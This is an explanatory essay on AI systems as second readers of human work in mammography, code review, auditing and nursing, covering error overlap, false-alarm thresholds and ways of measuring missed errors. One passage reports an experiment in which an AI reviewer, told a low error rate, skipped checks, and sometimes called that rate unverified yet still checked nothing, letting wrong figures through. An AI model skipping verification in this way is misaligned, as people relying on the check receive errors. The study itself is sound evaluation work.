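# AI as a second reader of human professional work: what a checker needs and how it is tested

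## What a second reader does, and where AI has become one

A second reader examines a case that a colleague has already judged, or work that a colleague has finished, to find errors. Hospitals, software companies and audit firms have long paid people to do this, and AI systems now do part of it. They read mammograms alongside radiologists, comment on programmers' changes before release, look for mistakes in clinicians' notes, and test whole ledgers where an auditor would have tested a sample. Having AI check people's work is reverse oversight, since discussions of AI oversight are usually about people checking machines.

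The first reader is the professional whose work is being examined, and the second reader, or checker, is the person or system that examines it. A flag is the checker's statement that something may be wrong. A program that looks for mistakes in a note the doctor wrote is a checker, whereas a program that drafts the note is a generator, because it produces the work.

### How three professions arrange a second look

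Breast screening has the most formal version of second reading. The British National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. Two trained readers each examine the images and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. She returns to routine screening if both pass her, and the case goes to arbitration if they disagree. Some services let a third reader settle it and others convene a small panel, according to the official *Arbitration guidance*. Services also differ in which cases they arbitrate. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) describes two London centres, one that arbitrates only disagreements and another that arbitrates every recall, including those on which both readers agree.

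In software, the second look is code review. A programmer submits a proposed change, and a colleague reads the changed lines, writes comments, and either asks for revisions or approves the change, which can join the shared code only after approval. The reviewer starts from the author's finished code, usually with the author's explanation attached.

Auditors do both kinds of checking. In re-performance, they repeat a calculation or a bank reconciliation from the original documents and compare their result with the company's, much as a second reader does with a mammogram. A senior auditor's review of a junior's working papers is closer to code review, because the junior's conclusion is already on the page. The screening data show that seeing the first conclusion before checking matters a good deal.

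### Hits, misses and false alarms

Much of what is known about human second reading comes from CO-OPS, a trial at 46 English screening centres between 2012 and 2014. The trial was originally about reader fatigue, but several studies of double reading have since used its records. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used them to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. The counts below are for the 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision. The rows give the final decision after arbitration.

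| | Cancer found at screening or within three years | No cancer recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 3,399 (hits) | 11,750 (false alarms) | 15,149 |
| Not recalled | 724 (misses) | 366,617 (correct clearances) | 367,341 |
| Total | 4,123 | 378,367 | 382,490 |

A miss, or false negative, is a cancer in a woman the programme did not recall. Some of these 724 tumours will have grown after the mammogram, so no reader could have seen them. A false alarm, or false positive, is the recall of a woman without cancer.

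Sensitivity is the share of cancers that led to a recall, here 3,399 of 4,123, or 82.4%. Computer scientists call this quantity "recall", but in screening the word means inviting a woman back. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, here 96.9%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of recalled women who had cancer, here 3,399 of 15,149, or 22.4%. Precision is low despite the high specificity because the disease is rare. About 1% of these women had cancer, so recalling 3% of the rest produced more than three false alarms for every cancer found.

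Most AI systems give each case a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, called the operating point, at which the system flags a case. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 studies, includes a Danish simulation that ran one system at two thresholds in place of the second reader. With the lower threshold, the pathway recalled 3.36% of women and found 5.53 cancers per 1,000. With the higher one, it recalled 2.71% and found 5.13. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

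### What a human second reader adds

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) analysed a year of CO-OPS records on 805,206 women. The first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of them. Recalling every woman whom at least one reader wanted to recall would have raised the rate to 6.19%, but arbitration cut it to 4.08%, below the first reader's rate. The second reader alone caught 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers that the programme detected.

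The second reader alone picked out about 11,600 women (the combined total minus the first reader's recalls), or roughly 18 for each extra cancer. The extra cancers were milder on average. The invasive ones were smaller (14.2 mm against 16.7 mm), and 30.5% of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, against 22.0% of the others. Some such tumours would never have harmed the woman, so it is uncertain how much good it does to find them.

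*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed a Dutch cohort of 99,013 mammograms and also found that a second reader caught more cancers. The second reader added 82 cancers to the first reader's 616 but recalled another 612 women to do so, which raised the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. Adding a reader makes a programme catch more cancers but also raise more false alarms. In England, the recall rate fell because arbitration brought the false alarms back under control.

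That safeguard works only if readers disagree. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screen, Cooper and colleagues estimated that the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the first decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had passed the woman, the second reader's recall rate was nearly the same either way (2.32% against 2.33%). So seeing the first decision seems to have influenced second readers only towards recall. At centres that arbitrate only disagreements, a recall both readers agree on skips arbitration. Precision after arbitration was 22.1% with the decision hidden and 20.6% with it visible, counting only cancers detected at screening. The number of cancers found barely differed.

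These figures are observational and need some caution. First readers also recalled fewer women in the hidden condition, even though they decided before there was a second opinion to influence them, so some of the gap probably reflects differences between centres. The five-point shift in agreement is harder to explain that way, because it appears specifically where the second reader had a recall to copy.

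Hospital medication is a less encouraging case. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify a drug before one of them gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One linked double checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

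The weak results may have more to do with how nurses check than with checking itself. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the prescription and the drug without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse says what the drug and dose should be, and the second tends to look for that answer. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished the two. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still finds no high-quality evidence of a reliable benefit. It lists everyday obstacles: interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and no second nurse nearby. It also notes that each nurse may rely on the other to be careful, and that juniors hesitate to question a senior's preparation.

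### Computer-aided detection, the first machine reader

Software served as a second reader in mammography well before the current generation of AI. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the ImageChecker M1000, the first computer-aided detection (CAD) software for screening. *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, explains that a laser scanner digitised the film and two algorithms searched the image in parallel. One looked for calcifications, defined as at least three spots above a set brightness, and the other for masses with lines radiating from the centre. The developers had trained the software on only several hundred cases. It marked suspicious areas, and radiologists generally looked at the marks after making their own interpretation. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes this arrangement as a "second pair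 of eyes".

American clinics were slow to buy computer-aided detection (CAD) until insurance paid more for its use. In 2001 radiologists used CAD on less than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that by 2016 more than 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had a CAD system.

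Evidence from routine practice came after facilities had already bought computer-aided detection (CAD) software. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 429,345 mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 US facilities, seven of which had adopted CAD. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a news release from the US medical research agency, summarises the results. When radiologists used the software, they recalled 32% more women, and 20% more women had a biopsy, but there was no clear effect on cancer detection. For every mark the software placed on a cancer, radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks.

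Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison with later software and 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result.

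One large trial, however, suggests that computer-aided detection (CAD) can help. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on 31,057 women at three English centres, most of whom had their films read both by two readers and by a single reader with CAD. Double reading caught 199 of 227 cancers and single reading with CAD caught 198, though its recall rate was slightly higher (3.9% against 3.4%). If two readers normally find more cancers than one, the software must have helped. The trial tested CAD under a controlled protocol in a programme used to double reading, whereas the American studies observed ordinary clinics that had chosen whether to buy it. Neither result rules out the other, but the large American cohorts are the better guide to what happened to most American women.

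All of these results concern old software, in which programmers specified by hand which features of an image to measure. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* points out that since 2012, deep neural networks, which learn the features from examples, have clearly outperformed that approach in image recognition. The accuracy figures from 2007 and 2015 are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a system on sale in 2026 is. Sorting through false marks remains a burden, which better software reduces only as far as it raises precision.

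### Four places for an AI system

Current systems can act as an independent second reader as well as mark images, and the review by Sossavi and colleagues found this second-reader design to be the most common. The system scores the mammogram, a score above the threshold counts as a vote to recall, and a human arbitrates if the radiologist voted differently. A simpler version has no arbitration and recalls the woman if either vote is to recall.

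An AI system can also make an extra read after the humans have finished. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, tested this by adding an AI read to those of both radiologists, with disagreements going to the usual consensus meeting. The extra read saves no labour and is meant only to catch more. A checker of code, clinical notes or accounts naturally reads last too, since the work has to exist before it can be checked.

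Prompts shown during the reading are the direct successor to CAD. The radiologist sees marks, heat maps or a risk score while looking at the image. This output can affect the result only through the radiologist's judgement.

In triage, the AI reads each case first, and its score determines how many people read it afterward. Some versions clear the lowest-risk mammograms with no human reader, and some also recall the highest-risk ones automatically. The Swedish MASAI trial used a more limited version, in which at least one person read every mammogram and two read those with the highest scores. Triage fits the idea of a checker only loosely, because when the software clears a mammogram that no person will read, there is no second reader to catch a miss.

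Staff shortages explain much of the interest in replacement and triage. Warren and colleagues note that the UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, and that this shortfall is forecast to reach 40% by 2028. In the review's pooled results, pathways with AI found about as many cancers as two human readers.

### Three demands on a checker

A checker has to catch all but a few of the errors the first reader missed. High overall sensitivity does not guarantee this, because a system could find every obvious cancer and none of the subtle ones the radiologist missed. The more useful figure is the catch rate on the human's misses, which is sensitivity measured only on those cases.

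A second reader also has to keep its answer when the first reader is wrong. Deference means moving towards the first reader's answer because that reader gave it, as some English second readers apparently did. A mammography system that receives only the image cannot defer, because it never receives the radiologist's decision. A language model checking a finished note or a code change can, because it reads the author's conclusion, often with the author's reasons.

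A second reader also has to leave the person's own judgement intact. Two biases can distort that judgement: anchoring, which is the pull of an opinion seen beforehand, and automation bias, which is following a machine against the evidence, whether it flags something or flags nothing. The effect of a missing flag is easier to overlook. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study by Taplin and colleagues in which radiologists were significantly less likely to call a visible, non-calcified lesion abnormal when the software had left it unmarked.

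## How much a second check can add, in theory

Imagine an office with 10,000 files, 100 of which contain an error. A professional reads them all, catches 80 of the errors and misses 20. A checker then reads the same files. An error survives only if both readers miss it, so the share of errors that survive, the residual miss rate, is:

residual miss rate = human's miss rate × checker's miss rate on the errors the human missed

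The share of errors that both readers miss equals the human's miss rate multiplied by the checker's miss rate on the errors the human missed. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and holds however the two readers work. The checker's overall miss rate is easier to get, but it can replace the second factor only if the checker is no more likely to miss an error the human missed than one the human caught.

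Both checkers in the table have a sensitivity of 80%.

| | Checker with independent errors | Checker with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 80 errors the human caught | 64 | 72 |
| Caught, of the 20 errors the human missed | 16 | 8 |
| Errors left after both readings | 4 | 12 |

A test of overall sensitivity could not distinguish these two, yet one leaves three times as many errors as the other. The number left could range even more widely, from zero if the human had caught all 20 errors the checker missed, to 20 if both missed the same ones and the second reading added nothing.

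### Why two readers miss the same errors

Software engineers worked out the mathematics of shared misses in the 1980s to find out how much reliability they would gain if separate teams wrote the same program and the versions ran side by side. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that versions written by teams that had no contact would still tend to fail together. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods.

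The argument carries over to checking. Let h be the probability that the human misses a particular error and c the probability that the checker misses it. If the two work separately, the probability that both miss that error is h × c. But errors differ in difficulty, so h and c vary from one error to the next. Averaging over all the errors gives:

average of (h × c) = (average h × average c) + covariance of h and c

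The covariance is positive if errors that are hard for the human to catch also tend to be hard for the checker, and negative if they tend to be easy for the checker.

A simple pattern produces the 12 surviving errors in the table. Suppose a third of the errors are hard and the rest are easy. Each reader misses a hard error with probability 0.6 and never misses an easy one, so each misses 20% overall. Both miss a hard error with probability 0.36, so the probability that both miss an error picked at random is a third of that, or 0.12. The product of their overall miss rates is only 0.04, and the covariance supplies the other 0.08. Their misses are correlated even though neither has seen the other's answer, because both miss only hard errors. The human's miss is evidence that the error is hard, which raises the chance that the checker misses it from 20% to 60%.

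If both readers use the same method, h and c are equal for every error, so their covariance is a variance and cannot be negative. When errors vary in difficulty, repeating a check therefore does worse than the simple product, and only a different kind of check can match or beat that product.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, each of which used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million further cases. Even the least reliable program failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures at the same individual rates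 would have produced only about 126.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everybody, or that testing may remove the one-off mistakes and leave the common ones. Rereading could have the same effect as testing in an office where people check their own work before passing it on.

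Shared faults reduced the benefit of using several programs but did not remove it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, point out that in the same experiment, systems that took a majority vote among three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

*Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) used data from an experiment on railway signalling software, in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students read the code and 36 ran tests on it. In one program, the readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and the testers missed 49.3%. Multiplying those rates gives 21.7% as the share that a reader and a tester would both miss, but calculating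 it fault by fault gives 17.9%, because the two groups tended to miss different faults. In the other program, faults that were hard for one group were slightly more likely to be hard for the other, so the pair would miss 19.9% rather than the 19.4% that multiplying gives.

In both programs, one code reader plus one tester would leave fewer faults than two code readers (who would leave 25.3% and 23.5%), even though the testers were the weaker group. Sixteen faults are too few to tell how often this happens, but the result shows that an AI system less accurate than a human colleague can be the better second reader, provided it tends to miss different errors than the first reader does.

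*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applied this reasoning to mammography software that marks suspicious areas, using invented figures of realistic size. Nine in ten cancers are easy to detect, and radiologists miss 14% of these when the software marks them and 18% when it does not. For the difficult tenth, the rates are 40% and 90%. Overall, radiologists using the software miss 18.9% of cancers. If the software missed a tenth as many easy cancers, that rate would fall only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. Even if the software marked every cancer, radiologists would still miss 16.6%, because they dismiss some correct marks.

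Few studies measure how much human and AI errors overlap. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a proposal for auditing the errors that clinicians and language models share, notes that reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require such measurements. It also cites evidence that radiologists and AI have difficulty with the same breast lesions. Human and model errors may still overlap less than the errors of different models do. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a test on synthetic legal evidence, correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between models but only 0.26 to 0.34 between humans and any one model.

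### When a flag is worth raising

The figures so far leave out false alarms. Suppose each checker wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 files that never had an error, which makes 495 false alarms. The checker with shared blind spots also flags 8 errors the human missed, so its precision on new findings is 8 in 503, or about 1.6%. The independent checker's precision is 16 in 511, or 3.1%. Even a checker that caught all 20 remaining errors would reach only 3.9%.

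Precision is this low because the first reader has already caught most of the errors, reducing the share of files with errors from 1% to 0.2%. A better professional leaves fewer errors to find, so a larger share of the checker's flags are wrong. For half its flags to be right while it catches 8 errors, the checker could raise only 8 false alarms, a rate of 0.08%.

Whether 1.6% is too low depends on the stakes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, set out the trade-off behind OpenAI's automated code reviewer. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the benefit of catching the error, V the cost of verifying the flag, and F the further cost of a false alarm, such as lost trust. Verification costs the same either way, so the expected value of raising the flag is:

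p × B − V − (1 − p) × F

This is positive when:

p > (V + F) / (B + F)

Suppose that an undetected error in the office takes ten hours to put right later, so B is 600 minutes, and that V and F are 5 minutes each. The threshold is then 10/605, or 1.65%, just above the precision of the checker with shared blind spots. That checker's 8 catches save 4,800 minutes, but its 503 flags take up 4,990. The independent checker has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but it saves 9,600 minutes and takes up 5,030, so it saves time overall.

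However, the rule applies to each flag separately, so a batch that loses money on average can still contain many flags worth raising. If the checker's scores are reasonably reliable, the office can keep the flags above 1.65% and drop the others. The threshold also depends on the kind of error. For a dangerous drug dose, B is so large that even a very doubtful flag is worth checking. For a typo in a private notebook, an example from Trębacz and colleagues, B may be smaller than V, so even a flag that is certainly right is not worth raising.

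Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. In the formula, F grows as false alarms accumulate, because each one makes people more likely to ignore the next true flag.

### What an arbiter can lose

A flag corrects an error only if someone acts on it. With precision at 1.6%, the arbiter sees about 62 false alarms for every true flag and will probably reject some of the true ones. If the arbiter rejects half of the true flags, the checker with the shared blind spot corrects 4 errors instead of 8, and 16 remain instead of 12. The independent checker corrects 8 instead of 16, which leaves 12. A careless arbiter can therefore leave as many errors uncorrected as a large shared blind spot does.

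The value of a second check depends on the share of the human's misses it catches, multiplied by the share of those true flags the arbiter accepts. Rejections also raise the threshold for flagging, because a true flag is now worth only half of B on average. In the office, the threshold roughly doubles, to 3.3%.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found the same symmetry in a simulation of SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In the standard scenario, AI flags 80% of the detectable payment errors and human reviewers correct 80% of the errors it flags. When reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions could meet the target for payment errors if either figure was lowered to 60%, and 21 could if either was raised to 100%.

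### When the first reader relaxes

These calculations assume that the professional misses 20 errors with or without a checker. But someone who knows that a checker will follow may read less carefully. If the checker catches 40% of the errors the professional misses, its whole benefit disappears once the professional misses about 33 (20/0.6), because 20 errors then survive, as they did without the checker. That is a fall in the professional's sensitivity from 80% to 67%.

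That calculation assumes that the checker's catch rate stays at 40%, but the rate depends on which errors the human starts to miss. Someone who becomes a little more careless everywhere will miss errors they used to catch, and the checker finds 90% of those (72 of 80). At 33 misses, about 13 errors would then survive, and the benefit would disappear only if the human stopped reading altogether. The benefit disappears much sooner if the human relaxes only where the checker has flagged nothing, as can happen when its marks are on the screen during the reading. The checker misses eight of the errors the human used to catch, so if the human starts to miss those too, the benefit is gone at 28 misses.

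Reviewers who check less carefully are not necessarily being lazy. In the queueing model of *Queue & AI* (2026), careful review takes time that other work is waiting for, so the best policy is not to scrutinize drafts below a certain risk. That cut-off rises as reviewers get busier.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models an organisation that decides how much to spend on its people's skill. Under the model's assumptions, a better checker makes that skill less valuable while the checker is working, so the organisation invests less in it. In a numerical example with the most informative checker, 0.7% of errors get through while the checker works and 78.5% get through when it first fails. People with no training for the task would miss 87.4% of errors.

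In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues more broadly against adding safeguards without considering their side effects, saying that more guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: one cause can defeat several safeguards at once, guards can leave the work to each other, and managers can take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three. These are models, though, and cannot show how much a radiologist or programmer actually relaxes when someone else checks their work.

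### How hard a checker should look

Checking takes effort, and more checking is not always better. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives how long a rational person should spend checking a draft written by AI. The same mathematics applies to a draft written by a person.

A share q of drafts contains an error. If an error is present, the checker finds it within V minutes with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Repairing a detected error costs R minutes, and an error that escapes costs c minutes later on. After V minutes, a little more checking saves, per minute spent:

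q × (c − R)/κ × e^(−V/κ)

A rational checker continues until each extra minute of checking is expected to save only one minute. No checking is worthwhile if the error rate q is below the break-even rate, κ/(c − R), because the return then starts below one minute saved per minute spent. Above the break-even rate, the best checking time is κ multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of q to that rate.

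With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 and c at 600, the break-even error rate is 0.85%. At the office's original error rate of 1%, the check saves less than a minute per file, and at the 0.2% that remains after the professional's reading, it takes more time than it saves. A check ten times as fast would lower the break-even rate to 0.085% and make a second look worthwhile. Much of the theoretical case for a machine checker therefore depends on its speed, though this model leaves out false alarms.

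When the error rate in first drafts is above the break-even rate, a rational checker stops when errors escape at exactly the break-even rate. Better first drafts then save checking time but do not reduce the errors left in the finished work. Lijo's proof depends on the exponential search curve and on a checker who fixes the checking time in advance. If the checker instead stops at the first error found, slightly fewer errors escape when the drafts are worse.

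Trusting the author too much does more harm than trusting too little. If the true error rate is more than ten times the break-even rate, a checker who believes it is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 minutes less on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once escaped errors are counted. A checker who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. The exact figures again depend on the search curve, but Lijo proves that for any curve, too much trust never increases checking or reduces the number of errors missed.

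Lijo then tested some of these predictions with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the reviewer. It checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings and at most one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, which makes a full check worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

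When the reviewer was told the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but the change was abrupt. In 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2% it made none in three out of four reviews, and at 10% or higher it always made all nine. Partial checks would have had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors in a separate test. A full check caught every error, whereas in the theory some errors always escape because the search is never quite complete.

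Too much trust in the briefs had the predicted effect. When 30% of the briefs contained an error but the instructions put the rate at 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. Going by the times given in the instructions, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one, so all of that later work came from lookups it didn't make.

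This test used one model to check AI drafts, with the costs written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence of how an AI system would treat a respected professional's work. It does suggest that a warning may not help much. In another 40 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the author's track record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

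## How a checker's reliability is measured

An examiner can find a generator's errors by inspecting its output, for example by running a program or checking a sum. A checker's false alarms are just as easy to inspect, but the errors it misses are in files it passed, mixed in with the sound ones. Someone has to find those errors by other means before anyone can count them.

When errors are rare, a checker can be highly accurate and still miss most of them. If 1% of files contain an error, a checker that passes every file is 99% accurate but catches no errors. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 AI models on 1,860 steps of mathematical proofs that other models had written and human mathematicians had marked. The weaker checkers called nearly every step correct. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the correct steps and caught 14% of the wrong ones, while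 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 88% and caught 79%. If only 1% of steps had been wrong, GPT-4.1 would have been 97% accurate and Gemini 88%, even though Gemini was far better at catching errors. Both models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any checker of rare errors.

Testing how well a model produces work is a poor substitute for testing how well it checks work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Better solvers were more accurate checkers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in their own family. Lu and colleagues prefer a measure they call verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right, so a checker that accepts everything scores zero.

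A checker's measured reliability also depends on whose errors the test contains. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models checked answers to questions about medical images. They accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, and the odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the checker had made the error itself. An AI system that checks people's work may accept fewer of their errors, since it didn't make them, but confirming this requires a test on people's errors.

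### Waiting for errors to surface

Breast screening has the best-established way of finding misses, which is to count interval cancers, those that appear after a normal mammogram and before the next scheduled one. Cancer registries record these cancers whether or not any reader had doubts, so the count does not depend on the checker's own flags. Most programmes that screen every two years report between 8.4 and 21.1 interval cancers per 10,000 screens, according to Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*. The rate also depends on how common the disease is, how long a programme follows women, how well it traces their cancers and whether it counts the earliest forms. Houssami and Hunter therefore advise using the rate to monitor one programme rather than to compare several.

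The length of follow-up can greatly change a sensitivity figure, even when the readings are the same. Warren and colleagues followed women at two London centres for 39 months. Two human readers with arbitration recalled 92.6% of the cancers that the original screening had found. Their sensitivity falls to about 68% when interval cancers are included, and to 48.0% when cancers found at the next screening round are also included.

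Houssami and Hunter estimate that readers missed only 20 to 25% of interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) found visible signs in 31.1% of a Swiss series of 119.

This makes the denominator a matter of judgement. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, reviewed 46 interval cancers from Norway, knowing where each tumour had later appeared. Eight had been obvious on the screening images, ten had shown subtle but significant signs, and the other 28 had shown nothing specific or nothing at all. An AI system had marked the right place in 16 of the 46 (35%), including ten of the 18 with obvious or significant signs (56%). The denominator for the 35% includes tumours that no reader could have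 been expected to act on, while the 56% depends on what three radiologists thought visible in hindsight.

Researchers can avoid slow follow-up by running a new system on old images whose outcomes they already know, as Warren and colleagues did with mammograms mostly from 2016. However, the cameras and the readers may have changed since those images were taken.

### Replaying old errors and planting new ones

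Software teams can similarly test a checker on bugs that were later fixed. They go back to the change that introduced the bug and ask the checker to review it as if it were new. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses bugs that a human-written fix later confirmed, including some that had escaped the original review. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) has 584 such bugs, and the best review systems found about a third of them.

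Replay uses real errors that mattered enough for someone to fix, but it cannot include bugs that nobody has noticed. *CR-Bench-v2* also leaves out defects that a reviewer could not reasonably have caught, so its score does not measure the share of all bugs that a checker finds. A language model may also have seen the later fix during training.

Other benchmarks use human reviewers' comments as the answer key. The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) does this and gives no credit for valid comments that the humans did not make. This is almost the opposite of what a test of a second reader needs, because the key contains only errors that people caught. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of instruction files for AI agents, the tools OpenCode and Claude each caught less than 4% of the flaws that human reviewers had raised. That is strong evidence against replacing those reviewers,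 but it does not show whether the tools would find flaws the reviewers had missed.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) comes closer to the second reader's situation. Its 110 defective programs had passed one set of tests but failed a second, hidden set. The checker's score therefore measures how often it catches errors that an earlier check missed, which are likely to be the harder ones.

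Planting errors gives the tester the most control over what is wrong and where. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a checker of published AI papers by inserting 90 errors into copies of five papers they had co-written. The checker found 60% of them. They measured precision on a separate sample of 60 published papers, where people examined 316 flags and confirmed 263. If the checker also caught 60% of the natural mistakes in those 60 papers, it missed about 175. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, which is why Pandit and colleagues used only natural errors. The 60% also excludes any mistakes already in the five papers.

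Even an answer key that a computer applies automatically can be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official scoring programs of several benchmarks for AI agents. On 36 of the 106 tasks in one benchmark, the program gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. A checker tested against those marks would lose a point for a false alarm if it rightly objected to such a solution.

### Asking experts to read everything again

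A full expert re-reading covers both passed and flagged cases and involves no waiting. But it is expensive, and the experts can be wrong or disagree.

Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, gave 239 examinations from a Norwegian trial to five outside radiologists who did not know the outcomes. The set included 91 women whose cancer was found at the next screening round and 90 who were still clear at that round. An examination counted as suspicious if at least two of the five radiologists gave it 2 or more on a five-point scale, where 2 meant "probably benign". By that rule, 42.9% of the examinations from women whose cancer was found at the next round were suspicious, compared with 47.8% of those from women who stayed clear. The radiologists also differed widely, with one marking 16 of the 91 and another marking 45.

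When the same five reviewers saw the later images and the pathology results, they agreed that 17 of the 91 (18.7%) were clear misses. They needed this information to make the judgment, but knowing the answer also makes a reviewer more likely to see something. Houssami and Hunter cite a pilot study in which reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers classified more of them as visible than reviewers who came across such images in their routine work without being told.

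### Estimating what both readers missed

Capture-recapture needs no answer key. Ecologists use it to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Suppose a human finds 60 real errors in a set of files and an AI system finds 50, of which 40 are the same. The AI system found 40 of the human's 60, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all the errors, then its 50 are two thirds of the total, and the total is 75. In general:

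estimated total = human's finds × checker's finds / finds in common

Between them the two readers found 70 different errors (60 + 50 − 40), so about 5 remain that both missed.

The estimate holds only if the readers' misses are independent. When both tend to miss the same hard errors, they also tend to find the same easy ones, and the larger overlap makes the estimated total too low. In the imaginary office with 10,000 files, the human and the checker with shared blind spots each found 80 of the 100 errors, 72 of them in common. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 72, or about 89 errors. Together they had found 88, so the office would conclude that one error was left when there were 12.

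With only two readers, there is no way to tell whether their findings are dependent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts from hospital records, strongly recommends at least three sources, because testing two for dependence requires a third. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. An AI checker that has seen the human's findings and repeats some of them increases the overlap and lowers the estimate further. With one human and one machine, it is safest to treat the result as a rough minimum, after removing both readers' false alarms.

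### When only the flagged cases get a second look

Many organisations examine only the files a checker flags and archive the rest. Their records contain confirmed and rejected flags but no misses, so the checker's sensitivity appears to be 100%. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published a widely used correction for it in 1983.

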